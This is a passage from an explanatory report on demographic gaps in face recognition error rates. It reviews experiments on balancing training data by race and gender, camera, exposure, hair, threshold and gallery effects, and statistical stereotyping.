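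| People in the training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 Caucasians, 2,400 of each other group | 10.3% | 12.0% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 1.53 |
| 8,400 Caucasians, 1,200 of each other group | 9.3% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 17.0% | 1.83 |

The ratio was 1.64 when the training data was 50% Caucasian and 1.74 at 60%, so the gap widened at every step. Results for all four groups changed in the direction that the argument predicts, but the changes were small. Halving the number of people from each group in the training data worsened results by 0.2 percentage points for Indians and 0.3 for Asians.

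Neto and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test in 2025. They started from BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each group, and removed a random half of one group at a time, leaving the others alone. These are the error rates, with the halved group in bold:

| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 3.33% | 5.12% | 5.78% | 6.62% |
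| Half the Caucasians removed | **4.40%** | 5.37% | 6.20% | 6.52% |
| Half the Indians removed | 3.70% | **5.98%** | 6.15% | 6.62% |
| Half the Asians removed | 3.57% | 5.33% | **7.05%** | 6.55% |
| Half the Africans removed | 3.92% | 5.72% | 6.18% | **8.08%** |

Each time, errors rose most for the group that had people removed from the training data. This is the best available evidence that having too few people from a group raises face recognition errors for that group, because the only other change was the total size of the dataset, which fell by the same amount in every case.

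The same table shows that balancing the training data did not eliminate the gap. With equal numbers of people, the error rate for Africans was twice the rate for Caucasians. Even when the training set had 7,000 Africans and only 3,500 Caucasians, the rate was 6.52% for Africans and 4.40% for Caucasians, so the number of people in each group can't explain why the rate was higher for Africans.

The table, read from the bottom row to the top, also shows the effect of adding 3,500 Africans to a dataset that has too few of them. The error rate for Africans falls from 8.08% to 6.62%, and the rates for the other three groups also fall slightly. Adding people is therefore different from balancing a dataset, which a developer can also do by removing majority faces.

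### Narrowing the gap by making the majority worse

Wang and Deng compared their two full datasets, using ArcFace both times:

| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World proportions, 38,000 people | 2.63% | 4.32% | 5.45% | 6.13% | 2.33 |
| Balanced, 28,000 people | 3.82% | 5.33% | 6.28% | 6.02% | 1.65 |

Wang and Deng conclude that training equally on all races reduces bias to some extent. The ratio fell, but mainly because errors on Caucasians rose by almost half. Errors on Africans fell by only 0.11 points, and errors on Indians and Asians rose.

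The balanced dataset is also smaller, which by itself lowers the ratio. When Neto and colleagues removed a random quarter of the people in BUPT-Balancedface, for comparison with their own method, the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.79 although the groups stayed equal in size. Errors rose for every group, but proportionately more for the best group. This could also explain some of the improvement that Wang and Deng found.

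Wang and Deng's unbalanced dataset has many more Asians than Indians, yet the error rate for Asians was higher. They take this as a sign that the number of people from each group is not the only thing that affects the error rate.

### Training on African faces alone

The most surprising experiment is by Gwilliam and colleagues, who set out to test whether balancing is the best choice at all. They trained networks on 89 different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies on Racial Faces in the Wild. A variance of zero would mean that all groups had the same accuracy. Four of the ArcFace results tell most of the story:

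| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| Africans only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| Caucasians only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Training on Africans alone gave less bias than balanced data and a slightly higher average accuracy. The mix of Africans and Asians in the last row had the lowest variance of all 89 training sets. A developer who selected training sets by variance alone would choose this mix, even though every group did worse with it than with balanced data.

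In a separate experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues trained models on all the photographs of a single group, repeating each training five times. As expected, the models were most accurate on Africans after training on African faces, and on Caucasians after training on Caucasian faces. But training on Asian faces didn't give the best results for Asians. ArcFace got 71.8% of Asian pairs right after training on Asians, 75.0% after training on Africans and 76.4% after training on Caucasians. Accuracy on Indians was also higher after training on African or Caucasian faces than on Indian ones, and the pattern held for all four training methods tested.

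This result appears to contradict the claim that a group's errors depend on its own share of the training data. Gwilliam and colleagues suggest that the many close-ups among the dataset's Asian and Indian photographs may partly explain it. They also found that the embeddings of Caucasian and African faces are more spread out, which may make these faces better for learning distinctions that apply to other people. Neto and colleagues found that removing Asian faces from the training data hurt performance on Asian faces most, which suggests that Asian photographs are useful in a mixture even if they make a poor training set alone.

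These results also call for caution because the networks were weak and the variances are noisy. Accuracies for the mixes were mostly between 70% and 80%, whereas the networks of Neto and colleagues got well over 90% of pairs right. Replacing 250 Indians with 250 Africans in one mix changed the variance from 6.9 to 10.8, so the difference between 13.5 for balanced data and 8.8 for Africans alone could partly be luck. The variance of 40.9 for Caucasians alone is too far from the others to be explained by luck.

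Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding photographs of one racial group can also improve accuracy on another. They started with 2,500 people in each group and ten photographs of each person, then added five more photographs of every Caucasian. Accuracy on Africans and Caucasians improved by almost exactly the same amount. They conclude that balancing the training data can help but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for balanced results.

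### Balancing men and women

Albiero and colleagues tested the same idea for gender. They trained a network 42 times, using seven subsets of each of two datasets and three training methods. Five of the seven subsets had the same number of people and photographs but different shares of women. The table shows results for networks trained on one dataset with a basic method and tested on white people in a collection called MORPH. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of photographs of the same person that the network recognised at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

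| Women in the training set | Men recognised | Women recognised | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 81.5% | 14.6 points |
| 25% | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 5.8 points |
| 75% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 76.9% | 90.5% | −13.7 points |

The network recognised women more reliably than men only when the training set contained no men. The training data can therefore reverse the gap, but equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. Even with about 5,600 men and 16,900 women in the training set, the network recognised men more reliably.

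In the table above, the gap was smallest when the training set was 75% women, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), which reprints some of the results, interprets them the same way. The original paper's abstract, however, says that a mostly male training set gives the smallest gap. Training on 75% women did not give the highest accuracy for men, for women or on average. A small flaw in the experiment is that the subsets with more women also contained more people aged 16 to 29 and fewer aged 50 to 69.

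Albiero and colleagues then tested balancing a dataset by deleting men, which is the easiest method. With the basic training method, deleting men improved accuracy for both sexes in every test. With a margin method closely related to ArcFace, it reduced accuracy for both sexes in six of eight tests. For example, when the network was trained on the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M and tested on the white faces in MORPH, the share of same-person pairs of women it missed rose from 0.61% to 0.91%. Modern systems tend to use margin methods, so deleting majority faces seems a poor way to balance their training data.

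A companion study, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020), also found that the accuracy gap between women and men persisted after balanced training. Pairs of different women had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men, while two photographs of the same woman had lower scores than two photographs of the same man. Hair may contribute to this, as may other factors that counting training faces doesn't measure.

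### Choosing people instead of counting them

Research from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on which people are in each group than on how many. Neto and colleagues halved the African group by keeping a random half, the 3,500 people who best fitted the label according to their classifier, or the 3,500 who fitted it worst. The error rate for Africans was 8.1% with the random half, 7.2% with the best-fitting half and 10.1% with the worst-fitting half. The choice of people mattered more than halving the group. Some of the worst-fitting people probably had the wrong label, which may explain part of the difference.

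The researchers then used the classifier's scores to prune the whole dataset. In the version that also favours people with many photographs, removing a quarter of the people barely changed average accuracy (from 94.79% to 94.73%) and cut the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's from 1.99 to 1.69. Errors on Africans fell from 6.6% to 6.3%. A version that does not use the number of photographs lowered the ratio to 1.16 after removing half the people, but it left all four groups with error rates between 7.8% and 9.1%, more than doubling the rate for Caucasians.

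*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* points out that studies reporting accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild usually give each group the threshold that suits it best. This hides the gaps in false matches between groups, and it weakens most of the experiments on race so far.

These researchers, at the University of Zurich, used one threshold for everyone and summarised the gaps with a Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when all the errors fall on one group. They trained ArcFace on both of Wang and Deng's datasets and tested it on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW):

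| Training set | False matches, RFW | False matches, BFW | Missed matches, RFW | Missed matches, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| World proportions | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Balancing nearly halved the inequality in false matches on one test and left it unchanged on the other. For missed matches, the larger, unbalanced dataset gave more equal results on both tests. The RFW figures for false matches are weak evidence because they change in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were only roughly eleven false matches across four groups. If so, a single extra error could change the result noticeably.

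The Zurich team's own remedy changes what the network trains on. The team added a contrastive loss, which compares photographs directly with each other, to ArcFace's usual loss. One variant concentrates on the ten strangers from the same group whose faces the network scores as most alike. This targets the rare high scores that cause false matches. On BFW, it narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. The Gini coefficient for false matches fell from 0.82 to 0.66 with unbalanced training data, from 0.44 to 0.42 with balanced data, and from 0.64 to 0.34 with balanced data and a larger network.

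Researchers can add minority faces to a dataset without finding more people by generating synthetic ones. Neto and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which researchers took 1,200 people, balanced by race, and generated versions of each person with a different ethnicity. This improved fairness but lowered overall accuracy. Generators also learn from photographs, so one trained on few Black faces may produce Black faces that vary too little for a network to learn to tell Black people apart.

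### Balanced data for gender labelling

Balancing has had clearer success with gender labels, where the software chooses between two answers and never has to tell strangers apart. Bahiru and colleagues trained the same classifier on three datasets, including BalancedFace, which they built to even out 189 combinations of age, race and gender. The share of people whose gender it labelled correctly was:

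| Training set | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 83.0% | 55.0% | 80.1% | 92.5% |
| FairFace | 79.2% | 65.0% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| BalancedFace | 78.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.5% |

The accuracy gap between white and Black women shrank from 28 points to about 6. But accuracy on Black men fell by 19 points while accuracy on Black women rose by 17, so the average of the two dropped slightly. The classifier trained on UTKFace seems to have labelled too many Black faces male, and the balanced data corrected this without making the classifier better at telling Black men from Black women. Each classifier was tested on photographs from its own dataset, so differences between the test photographs may account for some of the change.

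Dong and colleagues tested a gender classifier whose training set was 49.5% female. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it labelled 97.9% of men correctly but only 48.6% of women. Further training on FairFace, which is balanced across seven racial groups, raised its accuracy for women to 79.7%, while its accuracy for men fell to 95.4%. The gap closed, with accuracy at about 96% for both sexes, only after the researchers also trained it on a mixture that included other photographs from the same collection as the test set. The original errors may therefore have been partly due to too little training on that kind of photograph.

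The researchers also trained the classifier on FairFace without its gender labels, using the classifier's own confident predictions as labels instead. When they used all of these predictions, accuracy on women reached only 54.1%. When they used equal numbers of predicted men and predicted women, accuracy on women rose to 77.3%, but accuracy on men fell from 97.9% to 82.4%.

### Successive versions at NIST

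Commercial face recognition may have changed in ways that small academic experiments can't reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists followed successive versions of eight companies' software. Relative gaps fell for some companies and rose for others, and some achieved large reductions within two or three years of their first evaluation.

The differences in percentage points generally shrank even where the ratios grew, because the software was making fewer errors overall. Between 2020 and 2025, the rate of missed matches in NIST's main test fell by about two-thirds. Improving accuracy did not automatically close the relative gaps, so the companies whose ratios fell may have worked on them deliberately. Brendan Klare told the Federation that NIST's results had helped his firm identify and reduce gaps between racial groups. But a new version of the software can combine new photographs,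 a new network and a new training method, and NIST's figures don't separate their effects.

### What secret training sets leave open

The experiments support the claim that having too few people from a group in the training data raises errors for that group, though the size of the effect varies widely between groups and datasets. In face recognition, training on equal numbers from each group still left large differences between races and between men and women, and some of the apparent gains came from worse results for the majority. Balancing helped more with gender labels, but it didn't always close the gap.

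The regional comparisons make it likely that a shortage of training faces contributes to the unequal errors of deployed systems. How much it contributes to a gap as large as the 23-fold difference between West Africans and Eastern Europeans is unknown, because nearly all the controlled experiments measured accuracy or missed matches. Their datasets also had at most a few million photographs, while some companies may train on more than 100 million. A group that makes up 1% of such a collection could still include more people than all of BUPT-Balancedface, in which case a shortage might no longer matter much. The imbalance could also continue to do harm at any size.

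Companies rarely disclose enough for researchers to decide between these possibilities. If they published the number of people from each group in their training sets, researchers could check whether the products with the fewest West African training faces also have the most false matches between West Africans. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments could encourage companies to publish such descriptions without releasing the photographs. As a better test, a company could remove half the people in one group from its training data, retrain its product with nothing else changed, and send both versions to NIST.

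## Causes other than the training data

Balancing the training set narrowed many of the gaps in accuracy between groups but did not close them, so other causes must contribute. A system's errors also depend on its cameras, how people look in their photographs, the design of the network, and the thresholds and galleries that operators choose. Any of these can cause unequal error rates between groups even if the training set is perfect. They need different remedies, since adding faces to the training set can't restore detail that a camera never recorded.

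### Light, skin and cameras

Dark skin reflects less light, so cameras can underexpose it, a problem older than digital photography. For decades, photo laboratories adjusted the colours of their prints against Kodak's "Shirley cards", which showed white women. The media scholar Lorna Roth has documented how film and printing came to suit light skin.

The charts that technicians use to calibrate digital cameras have a similar gap. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports facial skin measurements from more than 1,000 volunteers. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the readings ran from 23 to 66, but the skin-tone patches on one classic chart ran only from 36 to 65. That chart has no patch for roughly the darkest 30% of the measured range. Vemury and Sirotin suggest charts whose patches cover the measured tones evenly.

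In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues tested how much the camera matters. Eleven commercial systems photographed a group of 363 people, and one leading algorithm compared all the pictures. The researchers estimated each person's skin reflectance from an enrolment photograph and fitted a linear model to separate the effects of different factors. Gender, age, glasses and height all mattered, but reflectance had the strongest effect. The systems took longer to process people with darker skin, and photographs of the same person got lower similarity scores when that person had darker skin. Reflectance also predicted these results better than self-reported race.

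The effect of reflectance varied between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. All the systems used the same algorithm, so the variation must come from how they took their pictures. The algorithm could still cause an effect common to all eleven systems. The study also measured only same-person scores, so its findings apply to missed matches and can't explain false matches.

Later tests found the same pattern more widely. Vemury and Sirotin report that skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and algorithm. Lighter skin was associated with higher scores among volunteers who identified as Black, but not among white volunteers. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that the median system in a 2021 test identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin.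 The best systems identified more than 98% of every group, so good equipment can nearly remove this gap.

Some systems fail to capture a usable picture of a face, and this happens more often to people with darker skin. Tests that count only completed comparisons leave out these failures. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), who studied face detection, recommend testing systems on varied people in realistic conditions before they are used.

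### Exposure and false matches

Bad exposure can cause false matches too. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) describes an experiment that sorted photographs by the average brightness of the skin, from strongly underexposed to strongly overexposed. The software falsely matched more strangers when both pictures were underexposed or both were overexposed, and fewer when the two exposures differed greatly. It missed more same-person pairs in all of these cases. Two nearly black pictures probably resemble each other because neither shows much of the face. A camera that regularly underexposes one group can therefore raise that group's rates of both false matches and missed matches.

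There is good evidence that dark skin alone doesn't cause false matches in well-lit photographs. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues on police mugshots of Black men. If dark skin caused false matches, pairs of different men with the highest similarity scores should have had darker skin than pairs with ordinary scores. Human raters found almost no difference in skin tone, whichever of two networks produced the scores, and a repeat with colour-corrected photographs gave the same result. But everyone in the experiments was Black, so the results don't show whether false matches come from other features that the men shared and that the networks might represent poorly.

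Because of overexposure, an automatic method rated one Black man's skin as type I, II or III, the three lightest of six types, in most of 150 pictures. After colour correction, most ratings fell between types III and V. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, warn that such measurement noise can make an effect of skin lightness look like an effect of race. When lightness is measured poorly, a person's race still carries information about their true skin tone, so a statistical model attributes the effect to race.

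The obvious remedy is to adjust the light or exposure for each person and retake bad pictures. Kotwal and Marcel report that balancing the brightness of photographs improved similarity scores for both white and Black women. They also cite a study in which better image quality narrowed the gap between Black and white people, mainly by removing very low similarity scores between pictures of the same person.

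Camera height can also cause errors. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes a "capture envelope" within which operators can expect recognition to work, with the head tilted up or down by no more than 5 degrees. At a distance of one metre, a lens 9 centimetres above or below the eyes is outside it. A fixed camera set for the average man would photograph many women from too high, and the resulting errors could be mistaken for an algorithm that is worse at recognising women. Sirotin (2021) uses height to illustrate this confusion between image quality and algorithmic bias. A camera that moves up and down would solve the problem, and newer algorithms also tolerate more tilt. Grother reports that algorithms matched a picture of him at 55 degrees to his 2004 portrait among 12 million others, although this result comes from only one person's face.

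### Hair, beards and visible skin

Women's hair often covers their ears and the sides of their faces. In the mugshots that *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes, the face filled 25% to 45% of the cropped image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. The network therefore has less of a woman's face to analyze, and a new hairstyle changes more of the image.

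In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether differences in how much of the face is visible explain why software misses more matches for women than for men. They blanked out the parts of every image where fewer than 10% of the women's pictures showed any face, then paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face area overlapped hers most closely. On these pictures, the software missed matches for Black and white women no more often than for men. The gap among East Asian celebrities, which had been the largest, shrank considerably. The software, ArcFace, had been trained on far more men than women, but its training was the same throughout, so the shortage of women in its training set can't have been the main cause of the extra missed matches.

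Sirotin reports a result from the eleven-camera study that fits this explanation. Men had higher same-person scores than women when the two pictures were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. Hairstyles and make-up are more likely to change from one day to the next than within a day.

Women still had more false matches than men after Albiero and colleagues equalised the visible face area, and they concluded that the network represents women's faces as more alike than men's. Face size doesn't seem to be the reason, because in separate experiments, balancing men and women on face width, on the variation in face height or on the ratio of the two made no noticeable difference.

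Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, offer another reason, which is that beards help the software tell men apart. A bearded man and a clean-shaven stranger look less alike than two clean-shaven strangers. In the mugshots, 70% of the pictures of white men and 90% of those of Black men showed facial hair, according to the researchers' software. They removed all pictures with facial hair or bald heads, then matched men and women on the area of the image that hair covered. They measured the gap as the distance between the average scores of female and male strangers, in units of the typical spread (d-prime):

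| Network | People | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Black, mugshots | 0.509 | 0.129 | −75% |
| ArcFace | white, mugshots | 0.246 | 0.185 | −24% |
| ArcFace | white, second collection | 0.224 | 0.061 | −73% |
| Trained on equal numbers of men and women | Black, mugshots | 0.410 | 0.085 | −79% |
| Trained on equal numbers of men and women | white, mugshots | 0.287 | 0.113 | −61% |
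| Trained on equal numbers of men and women | white, second collection | 0.204 | 0.023 | −89% |

The 75% is a reduction in the gap between average scores, although Bhatta and colleagues call it a reduction in the false match gap. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the men's average, the false match rate for Black women would fall from about 7.6 times the men's rate to 1.7 times. For white women in the ArcFace mugshot test, it would fall only from 2.7 times to just over twice.

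The matched sets were also small, with 684 mugshots each of white men and white women. In a check on 300 pictures of Black men, the facial-hair detection software correctly labelled only 32 of 100 clean-shaven men, so the Black men who stayed in the experiment may have been unusual. Gaps in same-person scores fell by 65% to 100%, but the researchers flag some of these figures as unreliable because few same-person pairs remained.

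Hair therefore explains much of the gender gap in missed matches, but its share of the false match gap is uncertain. Kotwal and Marcel cite a 2025 study by Kurz and colleagues in which the gender gap disappeared when men and women had the same facial attributes. That study used labelled photographs from VGGFace2, a dataset with known errors in the names attached to its photographs. NIST also found gaps between women from different regions, which can't be attributed to hair or beards without further evidence about how the women's hairstyles differ.

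A gap in error rates is still harmful if hairstyle explains it, because a border gate still rejects women who should pass. The operator can ask people to uncover their faces, as passport offices do, and the developer can train the network on more varied hairstyles. Testers can report results for ordinary photographs, which show what users will experience, and for matched ones, which help to find the cause.

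Ageing causes a similar problem for young people. Grother reports that one algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when it searched for them ten years after they were enrolled as young teenagers. It was most accurate on people aged 30 to 60. The practical remedy here is a more recent photograph.

### The design of the network

Two networks trained on the same photographs can still have different gaps in accuracy between groups. Samuel Dooley and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a range of architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers) and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how fast the network learns). According to Kotwal and Marcel's summary, architecture significantly affected the gaps between groups. A developer who picks a standard design for its high average accuracy may therefore pick an unfair one. Dooley and colleagues also ran an automated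 search for designs that were both accurate and fair, and found some that beat the standard ones on both measures. Their work mainly concerned gender, so it does not show how far design could narrow the gaps between regions.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in 2021 that algorithmic bias is not purely a data problem. One of her main examples was compression, which developers use to fit a network onto a phone or a camera. Pruning, a common method, deletes the connections that contribute least, usually on average, so it may remove connections that are important for rare faces. In experiments on celebrity photographs, Hooker and colleagues had found that pruning barely changed overall accuracy but raised errors on under-represented groups. The task was to label hair colour, so the size of the effect could differ in face recognition.

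Average accuracy hides such damage when the test contains few minority faces, so developers need to test each group before and after compression.

Developers can also change what training tries to minimise. Group-weighted training replaces each group's share of the photographs, which normally sets how much its loss counts, with a weight λ_g that the developer chooses:

L = Σ (λ_g × L_g)

Weighting groups equally makes a small group count as much as a large one. A stricter version puts all the weight on whichever group has the highest loss at that point in training.

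When groups are weighted equally in training, any loss of accuracy usually falls on the majority. For example, a change to the network might lower the minority's error rate by 2 percentage points and raise the majority's by 1. Equal weighting favours this change because the weighted average error rate falls by half a point (0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5). At an airport where 9,500 of 10,000 travellers belong to the majority, the change would prevent 10 errors among minority travellers and cause 95 more among the others. It could still be right if the minority had started with a far higher error rate, even though total errors would rise. Equal weighting also requires a group label for every training photograph, and it can make a network memorise the few minority faces it has.

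### Thresholds, galleries and the Amazon dispute

Operators can create or widen a gap in error rates between groups through how they use the finished software. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for each of the 535 members of Congress. The ACLU reported false matches for 28 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches.

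Amazon blamed the default threshold of 80 and a possibly skewed gallery. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Amazon considered the default more suitable for finding celebrities on social media. The ACLU replied that it was dangerous to sell a system that was inaccurate at its default setting and came with too little guidance.

The objection about the threshold is reasonable, because a search this large needs a strict one. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches correspond to roughly one error in 480,000. Yet one member in 19 was falsely matched, because each search had 25,000 chances to produce a false match. But a higher threshold would mainly have reduced the number of false matches. It doesn't explain why, at the threshold of 80, people of colour made up about twice as large a share of the false matches as of the members.

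The make-up of the gallery could explain that. In an example from Howard, Sirotin and Tipton (2020), a mostly male most-wanted list produces more false matches for men who aren't on it. By the ACLU's figures, a member of colour was about two and a half times as likely as a white member to get a false match. To attribute that ratio to the gallery alone, Amazon would have needed to show that about 72% of the people in it were people of colour, assuming that the software treated both groups alike and that false matches occurred only within a group. This is a rough estimate, because it treats all people of colour as one group.

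The Federation of American Scientists takes the test as some indication that Rekognition made more false matches on people of colour at that threshold. That seems fair, although the test produced only 28 errors. The ACLU was also right to test the default threshold, since many customers never change it. A strict threshold does little to protect people if investigators can lower it whenever a search returns nothing. Grother's slides illustrate a police search in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing and lowering it to 42 produces two "leads".

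Poor gallery photographs add to the problem. Grother gives the example of a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high similarity score with a stranger's. The Federation reports that low-quality gallery images probably contributed to the many false matches at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. It suggests a minimum score for returning any candidate and a ban on searches with images below a measured standard of quality. Grother advises operators to raise the threshold, keep track of who falsely matches whom, and avoid algorithms whose false match rates vary greatly between groups.

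### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An operator could instead give each group its own threshold, chosen so that all groups have the same false match rate. Kotwal and Marcel cite a study in which East Asian faces needed higher thresholds than white faces to reach the same rate. In 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues proposed a related idea, "dynamic face matcher selection", in *Face Recognition Performance*. The operator would keep several algorithms, each trained on a different group, and choose one to suit the person in the probe image.

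Both methods require the system to know which group a person belongs to. Kotwal and Marcel note that collecting such labels costs money and may break privacy or anti-discrimination law, while software that guesses them will sometimes be wrong. Even a few mistakes matter. In the earlier example with invented scores, a minority's false match rate was 1 in 740 at the shared threshold of 0.4 and 1 in 31,600 at its own threshold of 0.5. If the software mislabels 5% of minority people and applies 0.4 to them, the group's overall rate becomes

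0.95 × (1/31,600) + 0.05 × (1/740) ≈ 1 in 10,200

so mislabelling one person in twenty triples the false match rate.

Setting a higher threshold for one group also makes the software miss more people from the group it is meant to protect. A single threshold for a broad group ignores differences within it, such as those between young men and old women, and people of mixed descent may fit no group. Two travellers with the same similarity score could get different decisions because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids this unequal treatment and needs no group labels, but it causes more missed matches in all groups.

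### Why the shares of blame don't add up

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a gap each cause produces. Often there is no single answer, because one cause can multiply the effect of another. Suppose that a shortage of training faces raises the scores of minority strangers by half a standard deviation, and that underexposed photographs raise them by another half. The threshold lies four standard deviations above the majority's average:

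| Causes present | False matches per million pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32 |
| Training data only | 233 |
| Underexposure only | 233 |
| Both | 1,350 |

The cameras and the training data together add 1,318 false matches per million pairs. Fixing only the cameras would remove 1,117 of them, or 85%, and fixing only the training data would also remove 85%. But adding either cause to a system that has neither produces only 15% of the total. Both measures are correct. They differ, and the first two percentages add up to 170%, because most of the added false matches occur only when both causes are present.

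Causes can also depend on each other. Pruning damages rare faces because the training set contains few of them, and a network trained on more varied hair would lose less when hair covers a face. Kotwal and Marcel describe research by Atzori and colleagues (2022) in which patterns found for one attribute often shrank or reversed when the researchers considered several attributes together. An experiment that changes one thing at a time can therefore give a different answer in a different system. For an operator, it is more useful to know how many errors each remedy would prevent in the system at hand, and what it would cost:

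| Cause | Error it mainly produces | Evidence that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training faces | False matches within the group | Retrain the same network and change only the mix of people | Add new people from the group |
| Poor exposure | Missed matches and failed captures, and false matches if both pictures are bad | Photograph the same people with different cameras and use one algorithm | Adjust light for each person and retake bad pictures |
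| Fixed camera height | Missed matches for tall or short people | Compare scores with height within each sex | Use a camera that adjusts |
| Hair over the face | Missed matches, especially for women | See whether the gap shrinks when visible face area is equal | Uncover the face and train on varied hair |
| Differences in facial hair | Relatively more false matches for women | Compare women with clean-shaven men | Train the network to rely on other features |
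| Ageing | Missed matches, especially for people enrolled as teenagers | Compare pictures taken at known intervals | Renew photographs sooner |
| Architecture and settings | Either error | Train different designs on the same photographs | Choose a design by its results for each group |
| Compression | Errors on rare kinds of face | Test each group before and after compression | Compress less, or retrain afterwards |
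| A loss that the majority dominates | Either error for small groups | Retrain on the same photographs with different weights | Group-weighted training |
| Threshold | False matches if low, missed matches if high | Measure both errors for each group at several thresholds | Raise it for everyone, or set it by group where the law allows |
| Gallery | False matches for groups with many stored faces | Change the gallery and keep the network and threshold | Store fewer faces and remove poor pictures |

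## Statistical stereotyping: judging a person by the group

Statistical stereotyping is inferring something about an individual from group statistics. Some systems have to guess what a picture doesn't show clearly, such as the details of a blurred face, and they can stereotype by filling in whatever is common in a group or in their training set.

Statistical stereotyping differs from failing to tell members of a group apart. When a border gate makes a false match because the embeddings of different people are too close together, the network has discarded details that the photograph contained. A system can make a stereotyped guess even if it distinguishes everyone perfectly in good pictures.

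### Must a stereotype be false?

In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, the philosopher Blum (2004) describes a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group, held in a way that largely protects it from counterevidence. In one of Blum's examples, someone who thinks Finnish-Americans are dishonest treats an honest one as an exception and keeps the stereotype. Blum rejects the defence that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". If 6% of one group and 3% of another have some trait, the trait is twice as common in the first group, but 94% of that group lack it, while the stereotype implies that most of them have it.

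Blum accepts valid generalisations but limits what people may do with them. When Blum wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. On this view, a teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but could reasonably watch for early signs of trouble.

Beeghly argues in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* that stereotypes can be true. "Women are empathetic" may be accurate in a society that cultivates empathy mainly in women, since it does not claim that every woman is empathetic. Beeghly's main example is *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy wrote that mothers plainly have a better chance of forming a bond with the child, so the generalisation was not a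 stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may hold for most individuals and still be an unlawful basis for a rule. Beeghly agrees with O'Connor, because on Kennedy's view anyone could defend unequal treatment by showing that a generalisation is accurate.

Economists reached a similar idea through hiring. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps considered an employer who sees an applicant's test score and also knows the average ability of the applicant's group. The employer's best estimate is

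estimate = group average + r × (score − group average)

where r, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Suppose that r is 0.6, that two applicants both score 70, and that their groups average 60 and 50. The estimates are 66 and 62, so the employer prefers one applicant to another with the same score. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It can arise even when the groups have the same average. If both average 60 but the test's reliability is only 0.4 for one group, a member of that group who scores 70 gets an estimate of 64 instead of 66. The less an employer can learn about the individual, the more the group average decides.

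In the textbook version of the theory, as McCrate describes it, employers act on correct perceptions of group averages. Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) added that employers' beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* works through a case in which the groups begin identical. Employers who expect little of one group give its members fewer good jobs, so the members gain less from training and fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief accurate.

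Of these accounts, only Blum's requires the generalisation to be false or misleading. His other condition, resistance to counterevidence, partly fits a face recognition system. Mistakes made in use don't change the network's settings, but details in the picture can still affect each guess.

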